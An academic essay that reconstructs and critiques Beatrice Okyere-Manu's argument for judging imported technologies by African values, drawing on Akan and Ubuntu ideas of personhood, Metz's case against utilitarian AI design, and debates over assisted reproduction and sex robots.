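# Beatrice Okyere-Manu's framework for an African perspective on technological innovation

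## Okyere-Manu's work before 2021 and the moral traditions she draws on

Beatrice Okyere-Manu is a professor of applied ethics at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa. She works on environmental ethics, the ethics of technology and African ethics, which is moral thought drawn from the many, sometimes conflicting traditions of sub-Saharan Africa. Compassion in World Farming's short profile, *Professor Beatrice Okyere-Manu*, describes her as combining practical experience of community work with theory. Lesehits' *Beatrice Okyere-Manu*, a bookseller's author page, adds HIV and AIDS and ethical issues affecting African women to her fields. In 2018 she co-edited *Intersecting African Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Western Knowledge Systems*. Its subtitle, *Moral Convergence and Divergence*, refers to where the two bodies of knowledge agree and disagree morally. She was a senior lecturer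 and director of ethics studies at the same university when her collection *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* came out in 2021. In it, she asks how technologies designed elsewhere should be judged by African values.

That question depends on what the values are and who may speak for them, and Okyere-Manu had written on both before 2021. With Stephen Nkansah Morgan, she drew moral lessons from the ancestor beliefs of the Akan, a group of peoples living mainly in Ghana. In work with Elias Konyana, she also criticized tradition, arguing that a well-known southern African maxim about persons really refers to men.

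### Communitarianism and Ubuntu

Communitarianism is the view that a person's identity and duties come largely from life in a community. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye developed the idea in *Person and community in African thought*, a 1992 essay later reprinted (Gyekye, 2002). He begins by distinguishing a community from a mere association, in which people's interests happen to coincide. Members of a community think of themselves as members first and share goals and values that they are ready to defend. On this view, people do not choose to enter community life, and they are incomplete without it. Gyekye cites an Akan maxim that a human being, unlike a palm tree, is not self-sufficient.

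Another Akan maxim, "one tree does not make a forest," seems to imply the opposite, that individuals come first and the community is only their sum, but Gyekye thinks the analogy fails. A tree can grow alone in an empty place, whereas a child cannot develop alone, and even an adult chooses among goals that come from an existing culture. Gyekye therefore grants the community priority over the individual, though he later firmly defends the individual against it.

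Gyekye therefore arrives at an ethic of duty, in which people should help others because the others are in need, whether or not anyone has a right to the help. He sees no point in separating duty from good deeds "beyond the call of duty". He explains the basis of this ethic in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *African Ethics*, where he argues that African morality rests on human welfare rather than divine command, though religion helps to motivate people. He illustrates the common good with an Akan art motif of a crocodile with two heads and one stomach. The common good in this sense is what every member of a community needs to live well, such as peace, dignity and justice, so it cannot in principle conflict with any member's basic good, though people disagree in practice about what it requires.

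Ubuntu is a southern African ethic that people often sum up as "a person is a person through other persons", in Zulu *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*. The word means "humanness", as Metz (2019) explains in *The African Ethic of Ubuntu*, and one shows it by prizing communal relationships. The maxim rests on what philosophers call normative personhood, the idea that one becomes a person in the full sense by living well with others, and can do so to a greater or lesser degree. The Shona of Zimbabwe have a related word, *hunhu*, and Gyekye reports that Shona speakers call someone immoral by saying that he has no *hunhu*, or character.

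Ubuntu is fairly young as a written philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hunhu/Ubuntu in the Traditional Thought of Southern Africa* dates its first generation of scholars to the 1980s and early 1990s. These scholars differed in emphasis. Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange linked ubuntu with humanism, Mogobe Ramose defined it as humaneness, and Desmond Tutu treated it as a philosophy of conflict resolution. Critics have since doubted that the idea is clear or that it represents the continent.

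Okyere-Manu connects the Ghanaian and southern African strands. In *The Belief in and Veneration of Ancestors in Akan Traditional Thought*, Morgan and Okyere-Manu (2020) describe the Akan idea of well-being as closely aligned with Ubuntu, since both tie one person's progress to the progress of the group. They take most of their examples from the Akan but think the lessons apply beyond them. Gyekye is a little more careful. He holds only that Akan values recur elsewhere, with adjustments, and denies that Akan ethics is African ethics in miniature. The difference matters for anyone who uses a Ghanaian custom to reach a verdict based on "African values", because the adjustments might be exactly the points on which two societies disagree about a new device.

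### The Akan person

The Akan word *onipa* means both "human being" and "person". When someone is persistently cruel or selfish, Akan speakers say *onnye onipa*, "he is not a person", though they still consider him human. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, Kwasi Wiredu, another Ghanaian philosopher, explained this usage by treating being human as all or nothing and being a person as a matter of degree that takes effort. His example is Kenneth Kaunda, the former president of Zambia, who praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person".

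To become a true person, one must marry and have children, though that is not enough. Husband and wife should run the household as equal partners and keep the children healthy and well fed, and a man who also raises distant relatives or unrelated children gains high standing. Weddings, births, illnesses and deaths in the lineage create urgent obligations, which a true person meets on time. A true person also works for the wider community by building bridges and roads, cleaning public spaces, helping to bury the dead, and joining credit groups and the village watch. Much of this happens face to face, so everyone notices who stayed away. Economists would call this a solution to the free-rider problem, the temptation to enjoy what others build without contributing.

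The ancestors stand at the top of the scale. Morgan and Okyere-Manu, relying on earlier scholars of Akan religion, list the conditions for becoming one: marriage, children, good health, a natural death in old age, and a good character. Wealth does not count, though using it generously does. Someone who dies bravely for the community can qualify without a spouse. So can an unmarried young chief, because certain women are permanently attached to his office as its ceremonial wives.

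Some of these conditions look indefensible now. Leprosy, epilepsy and blindness disqualified a person because people believed they were curses that punished wrongdoing. Morgan and Okyere-Manu concede that marriage and childbearing may no longer measure anyone's maturity, and they do not ask modern readers to adopt the list unchanged. They look for the purpose of the marriage and childbearing requirement, which they take to be the continuation and betterment of human life. They similarly interpret the health condition as encouragement to live carefully, but this works less well because careful living cannot help someone born blind. Still, identifying a custom's purpose and preserving that purpose is a useful approach when a new technology disrupts the custom.

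Every human being has an *okra*, which Gyekye translates as "soul" and Wiredu describes more narrowly as that whose presence in the body means life. Having an *okra* entitles a human being to basic respect and unconditional rights, so an idle adult may sink to the level of a mere human being but no lower. Infants have an *okra* and are owed the same respect, but on Wiredu's reading they are not yet persons. He says this is why the Akan hold no funeral for them, since a funeral sends someone off to the world of the ancestors and an infant has not qualified for the journey.

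An account that treats personhood as an achievement should allow people to fail at it without being at fault, and the Akan account does. Wiredu holds that people are responsible to the extent that rational persuasion or moral correction can change their conduct. If a woman behaves erratically, her neighbours will at first presume that she is failing as a person. If it goes on, her family may ask a geomancer, a kind of diviner, whether she is acting of her own free will. If she is not, the community gathers and declares that her mind is not to blame, and she is then considered not responsible for her behaviour rather than irresponsible. The standard also depends on a person's starting point, so nobody expects the same of a boy who grew up in a family of thieves. Freedom here means the ability to respond to reasons, which is compatible with heavy social pressure. Relatives and a diviner could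 mistake a dissenter for a sick woman. The test gives some protection against this, since a dissenter can usually explain herself, but only if the people around her are willing to listen.

### Wiredu and Gyekye on how far the community makes the person

Gyekye rejected the idea that personhood comes in degrees. In his essay, he names as his opponent the Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, who held that the community defines the person and that individuals can fail at personhood. The same objection applies to Wiredu's graded account, and the two Ghanaians have represented the opposing sides ever since.

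Menkiti and Gyekye disagree partly over evidence. Menkiti points out that English speakers call a baby "it", and that African societies hold little ritual mourning for a dead child. Gyekye answers that Akan uses the same pronoun for a man, a woman, a child and a dog, so by Menkiti's reasoning no elder would be a person either. He attributes the limited mourning to other beliefs, such as the belief that too much grief will leave the mother infertile. Both replies seem right, but they only remove two pieces of evidence for Menkiti's view and do not show it to be false.

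Gyekye's main argument is the logical point that someone must already exist to acquire anything. People gain status, habits and character over a lifetime, but they are persons from the start. The "useless person" of Akan speech has therefore failed only to achieve social status and is still a person. Human beings have reason and the capacities for virtue and choice by nature, and the community nurtures these but does not create them. A child, unlike a colt, has them in potential.

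Wiredu could reasonably reply that the *okra* already guarantees every human being equal basic respect, which is most of what Gyekye wants to protect, and that degrees of personhood are additional to this. Much of the dispute is then about whether the word "person" refers to the basic status everyone has or to what people achieve beyond it. In his earlier essay, Gyekye insisted that a human being is a person at any age, but in his later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he writes that personhood "is earned in the ethical arena" and that children are only potentially persons. He may have meant only moral personhood in the later text, but even so, he ended up much closer to Wiredu than the usual contrast between them suggests.

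The remaining disagreement concerns custom. Gyekye holds that the community only partly constitutes a person, and that individuals can step back from a practice, find it "inelegant, undignifying or unenlightening", and amend or reject it. Wiredu also leaves room for moral reformers, and those who persuade the community may become ancestors. If a reformer persuades nobody, however, the graded account puts her personhood in doubt, because the community judges how far she has attained it. On Gyekye's account, she loses respect but is still as much a person as before.

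Gyekye is a communitarian rather than a liberal, and he calls his position moderate communitarianism. It recognises individual rights, which follow from human dignity, as well as duties to oneself. But duties to others come first, and the community may occasionally override a right to protect its own good. His essay offers no test for when it may do so. This is an obvious target for criticism, because a right that gives way whenever the community feels threatened offers little protection. Matolino (2009), in *Radicals versus Moderates*, criticised Gyekye's division between a radical and a moderate communitarianism.

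Gyekye's essay does not discuss technology, so applying this debate to it is a reconstruction. Suppose the elders of a town judge that a new device offends a custom. If the community wholly makes the person, a member who disagrees has no basis for objecting, and the conflict with custom nearly settles the matter. If the community makes the person only in part, somebody still has to show that the custom deserves to survive and that the user has no right that outweighs it. Okyere-Manu's own position in the debate is not entirely clear. She and Morgan report Gyekye's moderate version, but they also quote Menkiti with approval and do not argue for either view over the other.

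### An illustration: a marriage the family wants

Efua, a hypothetical woman of thirty, lives in a Ghanaian town, earns her own living and has decided not to marry. Her parents and uncles want her to marry a man whose family they know.

Someone who starts from individual autonomy will ask whether Efua understands her choice and makes it freely. If she does, the decision is hers alone, though her relatives may advise her.

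A communitarian would start with Efua's relatives, who have a stake in the marriage because it would join two families and continue the lineage that brought her up. She should therefore listen to them and explain her reasons. They have obligations to her too, including concern for how her life will go. A good outcome is one that everybody can live with. Efua might, for example, bring up two nieces, which Akan opinion rates highly and which would serve some of the purposes of marriage. If she still refuses to marry and the family will not compromise, Wiredu's account implies that she lacks a necessary condition of full personhood, though she keeps her basic dignity. On Gyekye's account, she loses only standing in the town, and she may be right to reject the custom.

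The contrast appears in field research as well as in philosophers' examples. A researcher who asks for only one person's signature assumes that the decision belongs to the individual. *Gurus and Griots*, an article based on community research in rural Ghana, describes the difficulty of applying informed-consent rules built on Western individualism where life is highly communal.

Asking the family to decide together may not be enough, though, because "the family" may mean only the uncles. Okyere-Manu and Konyana (2018), in *Who is umuntu in Umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu?*, make this point about women in polygynous marriages among the Ndau, a people of Zimbabwe and Mozambique. Wiredu and Gyekye both treat personhood as gender-neutral, but Okyere-Manu and Konyana argue that the *umuntu* of the maxim, the person whose interests the community upholds and who can determine those interests for himself,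 is male. They add that this idea of the person has kept alive customs that harm women and girls in most rural African communities. That claim is sweeping, and they choose not to answer objections to it in the article. But the narrower point holds in Efua's case without it. If only her uncles speak for the lineage, their agreement shows only what they want, and someone still has to ask Efua and her mother.

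## The 2021 argument about technologies made elsewhere

Okyere-Manu turned from inherited customs to new technologies in *African Values, Ethics, and Technology*, a collection of sixteen chapters in six parts. It opens with the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a term for the spread of AI, robotics, biotechnology and connected devices. Later parts cover values in general, sex, personal relationships, bioethics and religion. She wrote the introduction, "Charting an African Perspective of Technological Innovation", and a chapter on sex robots. Other contributors include her earlier co-authors Morgan and Konyana, and Bernard Matolino, who had criticised Gyekye's account of communitarianism.

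According to its publisher, Okyere-Manu's book argues that certain technologies have benefited Africans but also conflict with African ethical values, because they were designed and produced "in and for a different setting". The argument below is a reconstruction from that summary and the contributors' work, and neither the numbering nor the wording is hers.

1. Africans use much more new technology than they produce.
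2. Designers build a technology around the needs and assumptions of the society they design it for.
3. Some of these technologies have benefited Africans.
4. Some of them, including some of the beneficial ones, conflict with African moral values.
5. Africans should therefore use African ethics to judge which technologies to accept, and on what terms.

### Consumers and makers

The argument's first step comes from a contributor, Morgan (2021), who in *Assisted reproductive technologies and indigenous Akan ethics* calls Africa "a great consumer" of modern technology but not a significant producer.

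Some scholars think this picture is part of the problem. In *What Do Science, Technology, and Innovation Mean from Africa?*, Clapperton Mavhunga (2017) complained that people discuss Africa as a recipient of technology rather than a maker of it, as if progress could only come from outside. He asked his contributors to treat Africans as thinkers who deliberately put both home-grown and "inbound" things to use. They wrote about metalworkers and potters before Europeans came, creativity with technology in Kinshasa, and mobile phones. EPIC's *Book Review* of the volume welcomed it as a corrective to writing that shows Africans merely as consumers of Western technology. In economics, Fu (2020) similarly reports, in the *Introduction* to a book on African innovation, a growing recognition that African firms innovate and that their innovations matter to African economies.

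None of this refutes step 1, which compares two quantities. A continent can produce important inventions and still import most of its phones, scanners and software. But the argument barely depends on step 1. A single imported device that conflicted with a local value would raise Okyere-Manu's question, even if Africa exported more technology than it imported.

Mavhunga's volume is more of a challenge to step 2. If users remake what they import, where a technology was designed does not determine what it will do. Toluwalogo Odumosu's chapter, "Making Mobiles African", concerns appropriation, in which people make an imported system their own by fitting it into their lives. How far users can do this depends on the technology. Several households can share one handset, but people who use a chatbot through a foreign company's website cannot change what the company trained it on.

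Mavhunga and Okyere-Manu are closer than this contrast suggests. Mavhunga warns that importing "rigid Western meanings" of science, technology and innovation threatens a self-determined African future. This warning makes the same point as step 2, but about concepts instead of machines.

### Whether a technology can be neutral

Step 2 depends on the claim that technologies are value-laden, meaning that their design or normal use favours some values over others. The opposing view is that tools are neutral and only their users do good or harm. The value-laden view has led researchers who study computing in poorer countries to question their own methods. Adamu (2021), in *Rethinking Technology Design and Deployment in Africa*, starts from their call for a critical analysis of how conventional design approaches work outside the West.

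In the 2026 Times Higher Education essay *In post-colonial Africa, the ethical neutrality of AI is pure fantasy*, republished by the University of Cape Town's EthicsLab, Agnieszka Piotrowska argues that AI is not neutral. Piotrowska, a film-maker and academic who has staged theatre in Zimbabwe, points out that colonial governments relied on communication systems for administration and surveillance. A defender of neutrality can accept that history and reply that the oppression came from whoever controlled the systems, since a telegraph line that carried a governor's orders could also have carried a rebel's.

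Her better argument, which she takes from the historian Diana Jeater, is that the way developers build AI makes it biased before anyone uses it. The training data, linguistic norms and categories reflect the historical dominance of the Global North, so an AI system will reproduce old hierarchies unless somebody deliberately redesigns it. A well-meaning user may pass on this bias without noticing.

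Even so, Piotrowska does not think this makes AI inherently oppressive. The bioethicist Jantina de Vries told her that people often describe the situation of Kenya's data workers too simply. The workers need protection, psychological support and stable employment, but many of these jobs provide income where there is little other work. So a technology can carry values without those values being bad. A seat belt, for example, favours safety over comfort, and few people object. Piotrowska also borrows Francis Nyamnjoh's idea of "incompleteness", that no person, culture or system of knowledge is self-sufficient. If he is right, African moral traditions are incomplete too, and an imported technology might occasionally reveal a gap in them.

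### From foreign origin to a conflict of values

The publisher's summary oversimplifies by attributing the conflict to foreign design, since a technology from abroad may serve a local value very well. For example, it would be odd to call in vitro fertilisation (IVF) un-African just because its inventors were British. Hiadzi, Woodward and Akrong (2023), in *Ethical issues surrounding the use of assisted reproductive technologies in Ghana*, report that IVF has enabled infertile Ghanaian couples to have children since it reached the country about three decades ago. They describe Ghana as extremely pronatalist, and among the Akan, having children is a traditional condition of full personhood.

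A technology made locally may also offend. Suppose a lender in Accra writes an app that messages a late borrower's relatives until they shame her into paying. The app degrades her and uses her family ties to collect the debt.

Abeba Birhane avoids the mistake in *Algorithmic Colonisation of Africa* (The Elephant, 2020). She objects to a business model through which large technology monopolies impose harmful values and interests. She says she does not reject AI in general, or even AI that Westerners originally developed.

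Step 4 therefore needs a separate argument for each technology. A critic should name the value, show that the people concerned hold it, and identify the feature of the technology that conflicts with it. If changing that feature would resolve the conflict, changing it is usually more sensible than refusing the technology.

Step 5 needs a further premise, because even a proven clash does not show which side should give way. A relativist could supply one by holding that each society should govern technology by its majority's values. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who contributed a chapter on AI, rejects this because majorities can be wrong, as nineteenth-century Americans were about slavery. He draws on African values because he thinks any long-standing philosophical tradition probably has some insight into the human condition. He calls values "African" if many indigenous peoples south of the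 Sahara have long held them and many other societies have not. They need not be held by all Africans or only by Africans.

That is a more defensible basis for step 5, but it makes steps 1 and 2 unnecessary. If African ethics contains a real insight, it applies everywhere, and a care robot that wrongs a family in Durban would also wrong a family in Oslo. Whether the robot was imported then makes no moral difference. Alternatively, one could argue that people who must live with a technology deserve a say in its terms, whether or not their values are correct. This keeps the connection with place and fits Mavhunga's concern for self-determination, but it also brings back the problem of Efua's uncles, since somebody has to decide who speaks for the people affected.

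### Metz on why AI should not maximize utility

Metz's chapter, *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*, comes close to meeting this standard because he matches particular values with particular design choices. He asks how developers should programme self-driving cars, nursing robots, weapons and mining machines. He treats the machines as tools, so the blame for a car that will not stop for pedestrians falls on whoever made it or let it onto the street.

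Metz argues against act-utilitarianism. A utilitarian machine would estimate how much well-being each action would produce in the long run, subtract the suffering, count everyone equally and choose the action with the highest total. Well-being means pleasure, satisfied preferences or positive emotions. Metz sees why this approach appeals to people. They already weigh results when they choose between cycling and driving to work, governments do the same in cost-benefit analysis, and programmers like a quantity that a computer can calculate.

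Metz's first objection is about dignity. He holds that a person has a worth above anything else in the world, which others must respect even when violating it would do slightly more good. This is a stronger claim than the utilitarian view that everyone's welfare counts. African thinkers have traced this worth to vital force, an imperceptible energy that comes from God, or to membership of a community. A utilitarian self-driving car would run down a pedestrian if that were the only way to get two critically injured passengers to the hospital in time, since two lives outweigh one. Metz holds that the pedestrian's right to life forbids this.

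This seems right, but it is hard to turn into code. Metz grants that a car that must hit either two pedestrians or one should apparently swerve towards the one. In both cases one person dies and two live, and in neither does the car use the victim as a means, since it would do just as well without the victim there. Dignity alone therefore does not distinguish the cases. Perhaps the difference is that the swerving car redirects a danger it already poses, while the car on its way to hospital creates a new one, but a programmer would need that rule spelled out.

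A utilitarian could also reply that people would be terrified of cars that ran them down for the greater good, so forbidding this would maximize well-being. Metz meets a similar reply in an older example, in which a sheriff frames an innocent man to stop a mob from killing two others, by stipulating that nobody ever finds out. That is much harder to stipulate for software running in thousands of cars. Metz also sets aside rule-utilitarianism, on which people should follow whichever rules would do the most good. He believes many of his objections apply to it but concedes that showing this takes extra work. That work is important here because programming a fleet is more like choosing a rule than choosing an act.

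Many African thinkers also hold that groups have rights. Metz cites the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which recognises a people's rights to resist domination, to natural resources and to development. He imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people to extract minerals for their own economies. If enough foreigners prospered, a utilitarian weapons system would help the enslavers, whereas a morally justified one would help the people rise up. The example is evidence against utilitarianism but gives little support to group rights, because enslavement already violates each person's dignity. A better test of group rights would be a policy that destroyed a people's language while doing little harm to any individual.

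The principle of "family first" shows the clearest match between a value and a design choice. A characteristic African view is that someone who can save either her mother or a stranger would do wrong not to save her mother. A utilitarian would flip a coin if the outcomes were equal, and save the stranger if that did slightly more good. Metz would have a household robot be hospitable to visitors but, by default, rescue the mother first, even if she is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy. The conflict with the African view comes from the instruction to count everyone equally, which a programmer can change.

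Metz extends this to hospitals, where a doctor's nursing robot should not neglect her long-standing patient just because another doctor's patient has slightly greater needs. This is more doubtful, because he himself calls it "patently unjust" for officials to use public resources to benefit their families at the expense of the general welfare, and a public hospital ward seems closer to a government office than to a home.

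Metz's last objection is that utilitarianism sometimes forbids self-sacrifice, though critics often accuse it of demanding too much. Suppose a mother and son are both hungry, and the mother would get slightly more good from the only portion of food. Utilitarianism requires her to eat it, but surely she may give it to her son. In the same way, a parent should be free to set a care robot to rescue a sickly child first in a fire. Metz credits the underlying point to the Anglo-American philosophers Robert Nozick and Michael Slote, so this objection is less distinctively African than the one about family.

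Metz admits that Kantians could accept his claims about dignity and self-sacrifice. Only group rights and family loyalty might set an African design apart from a Kantian one, and he leaves that question for later work. He also leaves open what gives people their dignity, because he can reject utilitarianism without settling it. In his wider theory he declines to ground morality in metaphysics, but Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, objects that he still relies on metaphysics when he derives people's moral status from their properties. The source of dignity hardly matters for the pedestrian in front of the car, but it could matter for a stranger with no ties to the community. The stranger's dignity is secure if it comes from vital force, but less so if it comes from belonging to a particular clan.

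Metz describes utilitarianism as characteristically Western, but at least one other contributor, Konyana, seems not to see it as foreign, since he subtitled his chapter on social media groups "An African, Utilitarian Perspective".

### Assisted reproduction and sex selection

The verdicts in two chapters on reproductive technology are of a different kind, but the chapters' titles do not match their online abstracts. The contents page of Okyere-Manu's collection credits Samuel Awuah-Nyamekye and Joseph Oppong with a chapter on sex selection, subtitled "An Ethical Evaluation and a Case for Its Adaptation", and Morgan with the chapter on assisted reproduction and Akan ethics. Online, the abstract under Awuah-Nyamekye and Oppong's names is about assisted reproduction among the Akan, and the one under Morgan's name is about sex selection.

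Either the abstracts or the titles were swapped, and the evidence suggests it was the titles. The reference list under Awuah-Nyamekye and Oppong's names includes works on Akan ethics and theses on assisted reproduction in Ghana, but no title in it mentions sex selection. The University of Ghana and PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, both attribute the sex-selection abstract to Morgan, though both may have copied the publisher's data. Most probably, then, Morgan argued for sex selection, and Awuah-Nyamekye and Oppong wrote the more critical chapter about the Akan.

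On that reading, Awuah-Nyamekye and Oppong start from the older Akan remedies for a childless marriage, which involved the family or the whole community. These included adoption and a form of levirate, a custom in which a man normally marries his dead brother's widow. They accept that the new technologies can bring joy to childless couples, but regret that procreation has become impersonal and that money has become central to it. This is a specific clash of the kind step 4 requires, but it lies mostly in how clinics do business, so a cheaper clinic that welcomed relatives would resolve much of the complaint.

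Involving relatives has its own dangers. In *This is what we call delayed humiliation*, Tetteh, Hiadzi and Boafo studied couples with infertility problems in urban Ghana. Childless couples there face informal sanctions from family and community members, and those who use assisted reproduction have to take care that the treatment does not bring more ridicule. The technology can thus relieve the stigma of childlessness but create another, and the relatives who were involved in the older remedies may be among those who stigmatise the couple.

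Sex selection means choosing whether to have a boy or a girl, for instance by testing embryos before implanting one. Morgan favours its controlled use in traditional African cultures, even for non-medical purposes, while bearing in mind that these cultures are patriarchal. Metz wants developers to change a machine's goals, while Morgan would leave the technology as it is and restrict how people use it.

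That qualification creates a difficulty for the 2021 argument, because sex selection may fit a custom. Where families prefer sons, it serves that preference, and a critic looking only for conflicts with local values would find none. The preference also varies. The Akan trace descent through women, so an Akan lineage needs daughters, while many other African peoples trace it through men. A rule for "traditional African cultures" as a whole would have to cover both. If the controls are to protect girls, whoever sets them will need a value, such as equal dignity, that counts against the custom as well as the technology.

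## Sex robots and human enhancement, 2021 to 2023

"Shifting Intimate Sexual Relations from Humans to Machines", Okyere-Manu's chapter in the 2021 book, is the fullest known application of her argument about imported technology. In the abstract, she says that new technologies such as the smartphone have brought Africans great benefits. Sex robots worry her because she thinks sexual relations are slowly shifting from humans, whom she describes as moral beings, to robots. She sets out to explore which features of African culture might suffer, given that she considers indigenous Africans conservative about sex.

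The philosopher Edmund Ugar responded to the chapter in *Sex Robots and the Objectification of the Human Body* (2023). He uses fellow philosopher John Danaher's definition of a sex robot as one that looks human, moves and behaves like a human, and has enough artificial intelligence to process information about its surroundings. This definition excludes vibrators and ordinary dolls. The first such robot, Roxxxy, appeared at a trade show in Las Vegas in 2010.

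### The dilemma and the price of a robot

According to Ugar, Okyere-Manu argues that sex robots pose a dilemma for Africans. Like everyone else, they live in a technologically globalised world and want to engage with some of what it offers. But their cultural practices hold them back, because the technology and the culture favour different things.

This is a dilemma only for someone who wants to use a technology and also accepts the custom against it, which is presumably the person Okyere-Manu has in mind. An elderly couple who find sex robots repugnant lose nothing by refusing them. A young man who wants one and thinks his grandparents' rules are out of date faces their disapproval, but not this dilemma. Many people must face it over phones or fertility treatment, but if Africans are as conservative about sex as she says, fewer will face it over sex robots. Much of the conflict over the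 robots may then be between members of a society, and the question becomes who may decide for whom.

Ugar argues that sex robots are an issue for Africa even if few Africans could afford one. Roxxxy cost between $2,995 and $9,995, and RealDoll, a rival product, cost more than $5,000. Ugar points out that values and technologies cross borders freely. Africans living abroad could bring robots home, and a few wealthy residents could buy them. This Is Africa reports that LuvLand, a chain of adult stores, has already brought life-size dolls to the South African market, and that the manufacturer Exdoll hopes to add artificial intelligence to its dolls.

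This shows that robots may arrive, but a few rich buyers can break a custom without endangering it. Ugar later also uses the price as an argument against the robots, saying that most disabled people could not afford them and that inequality might grow. The two points are compatible at today's prices, but if prices fell, the threat to custom would grow and the complaint about inequality would weaken.

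### Privacy, consent and children

The first value at stake is privacy. Ugar says that people in many African societies do not discuss sex or name sexual body parts in public, and use metaphors when they have to raise the subject. He grants that Europeans, Americans and Asians value sexual privacy too.

A sex robot kept in a bedroom seems to satisfy this rule, but shop displays, advertisements and awkward conversations break it. Ugar imagines a parent whose child sees a sex robot and asks what it is for. A parent who will not lie then has to talk about sex with a child who is too young for it. The complaint is fair, but restricting where shops may display the robots would address most of it.

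Custom also expects sex to be between two consenting human adults. A robot cannot consent, but Ugar assumes that today's robots have no inner life, so their users override nobody's will. The objection therefore depends on the requirement that a partner be human, which needs a reason. Okyere-Manu's phrase "moral beings" suggests one, since a robot can neither owe its user anything nor be wronged by him. Ugar adds that users might neglect the people around them, which is serious in societies where people become morally excellent through their dealings with others. Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, similarly uses Ubuntu to ask how relations with robots may affect people's moral character. On this reasoning, a robot could hinder normative personhood by giving its user less practice in patience and generosity. This objection is better than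 the one from privacy because it explains why the custom might be worth keeping.

The last value is procreation. Ugar names Okyere-Manu and Herbert Moyo among the theorists who present sex as primarily a means of continuing the community, though it is unclear from his wording whether she endorses this view or only reports it. Robots cannot have children, so a rule against all sex without a reproductive purpose would forbid sex with them, but it would also forbid sex between couples past childbearing age. A milder rule, that marriages should normally produce children, would exclude only robots that replaced spouses.

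These values can also conflict. Among the Shona, when a husband proved infertile, his brother or another relative would discreetly father a child with the wife. This served procreation, but it brought a third person into the marriage and raises the question of whether the wife was free to refuse. Anyone using these values to judge a machine has to rank them first.

Moyo wrote the companion chapter, "The Death of Isintu in Contemporary Technological Era", about sex robots among the Ndebele of Zimbabwe. In a short essay on the word *isintu*, he defines it as the normative way of life of the Nguni peoples of southern Africa, who include the Ndebele and the Zulu. It covers language, dress, food, marriage, taboos and respect for the dead. He writes that a human being is fully human in relation to the living, the "living dead" and those yet to be born. This may help explain why a couple's childlessness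 would concern other people as well.

Moyo takes most of his examples from the Ndebele because outsiders tend to treat Africans as one people, although the continent has over 1,000 major languages and cultures. Okyere-Manu and Ugar generalise much more freely about what Africans think of sex. Moyo's essay also makes the "death" in his chapter's title look premature. He describes *isintu* as varying with context and including what the Nguni have kept despite Christianity, Islam and colonial rule. It can probably survive expensive sex robots too, even if particular sexual customs do not.

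### Ugar on the humanlike body

Ugar agrees that sex robots conflict with African sexual custom, but he thinks Okyere-Manu and Moyo overlooked a more basic problem. He reasons that sex matters because the people who have it matter, so he first asks how the robots affect the idea of a human being. He concludes that their humanlike design objectifies the body, reducing a person to a thing.

Ugar cites the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti's ranking of beings, which puts God first, then spirits, humans, animals and plants, and finally lifeless objects. Like Metz, he does not settle whether human dignity comes from vital force or from community, since either would give people a worth that objects lack.

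Showing that a humanlike object insults that worth requires a further argument. Shop mannequins also copy the human body, and few people feel degraded by them. Ugar suggests that users will come to see people as they see their robots, but he admits that he has no empirical evidence for this. He also points out that a customer could order a robot modelled on someone he fantasises about. This objection is much more convincing because the person depicted could reasonably complain, especially if nobody had asked her permission. It does not apply to a robot with an invented face.

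Ugar tries to strengthen the point with Kant, who condemned masturbation for treating persons as means. On Ugar's reading, masturbation also wrongs the person being imagined. But this would make a private fantasy as wrong as a custom-built robot, and Ugar is fairly relaxed about other sexual devices. He calls a dildo "somewhat problematic" and suggests that designers could make sex robots that do not look human.

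Ugar mainly objects to the shape of sex robots, so his conclusion that they "should be eradicated" is narrower than it sounds. He also objects that manufacturers make mostly female robots to a stereotyped standard of beauty, and he fears that users will learn to expect passive partners. Both complaints concern features that a designer could change, unlike the conflict with procreation.

A defender of sex robots can reply that they offer intimacy to people who cannot find it elsewhere. LuvLand's operations manager, Patrick Meyer, told This Is Africa that disabled and socially withdrawn men benefit from dolls, and that some owners keep their dolls in the kitchen or lounge and talk to them. Meyer has a commercial interest in selling dolls, but his claim is plausible.

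Ugar replies that sex is morally acceptable only when both parties can return affection. He distinguishes robots from sex workers because sex workers are able to feel affection for a client, even if they do not. This argument is weak, since an ability that nobody exercises does not make a relationship reciprocal. It also does not show that a lonely man would be better off with nothing. Ugar's suggestion of a device that does not look human is more helpful, although it would do little for an owner who wants someone to talk to.

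### When a custom itself needs revising

Ugar disagrees with the tradition's emphasis on procreation. He says it "prizes only heteronormative sexual relationships", treating heterosexuality as the standard for everyone, and that "African thinking should be revised in this regard." He is partly correcting himself, since he also cites a 2020 work under his own name for the view that any African conception of sexual relations must put procreation first.

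This is hard to reconcile with another passage, in which Ugar writes that the community decides what is best for the individual, who should follow its values in sexual matters too. If African ethics consisted only of this, a gay man whose community condemned him would have no grounds for complaint, and Ugar would have no grounds for proposing a revision. Because he needs the tradition's idea of dignity to condemn the robot, he also needs some reason why its idea of procreation does not deserve the same deference.

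The difficulty affects Okyere-Manu's whole approach. A custom can be a standard for judging a technology, but it can also need moral criticism itself, so she needs a way to tell the two cases apart.

Gyekye's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry can be used to support two incompatible answers. It cites Edwin Smith's claim that custom is the norm of right and wrong, and J. J. Maquet's report that, for the Banyarwanda of Rwanda, the good is whatever tradition has defined as good. On this view, a custom could never need revision, because there would be no other standard to judge it by. Moyo comes close to this view when he writes, "That which is normative is Isintu."

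Gyekye's own standard is human welfare. By that standard, a custom is a society's judgement about what helps people live well, and such judgements can be mistaken or go out of date. He offers some evidence that people reason this way in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, where he quotes the sociologist K. A. Busia's observation that attitudes to the gods ranged from respect to "sneering contempt", depending on the gods' success. Gyekye adds that the Akan have let some unsuccessful deities die out. People who judge their gods by results can surely judge their customs the same way.

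But the test has to include a wife's own welfare as well as the village's peace. The entry also describes the ethics of the Lovedu of South Africa, for whom good conduct promotes smooth relationships and upholds the social structure. A wife who objects to polygyny disturbs both, so her complaint would count against her under a standard of social harmony.

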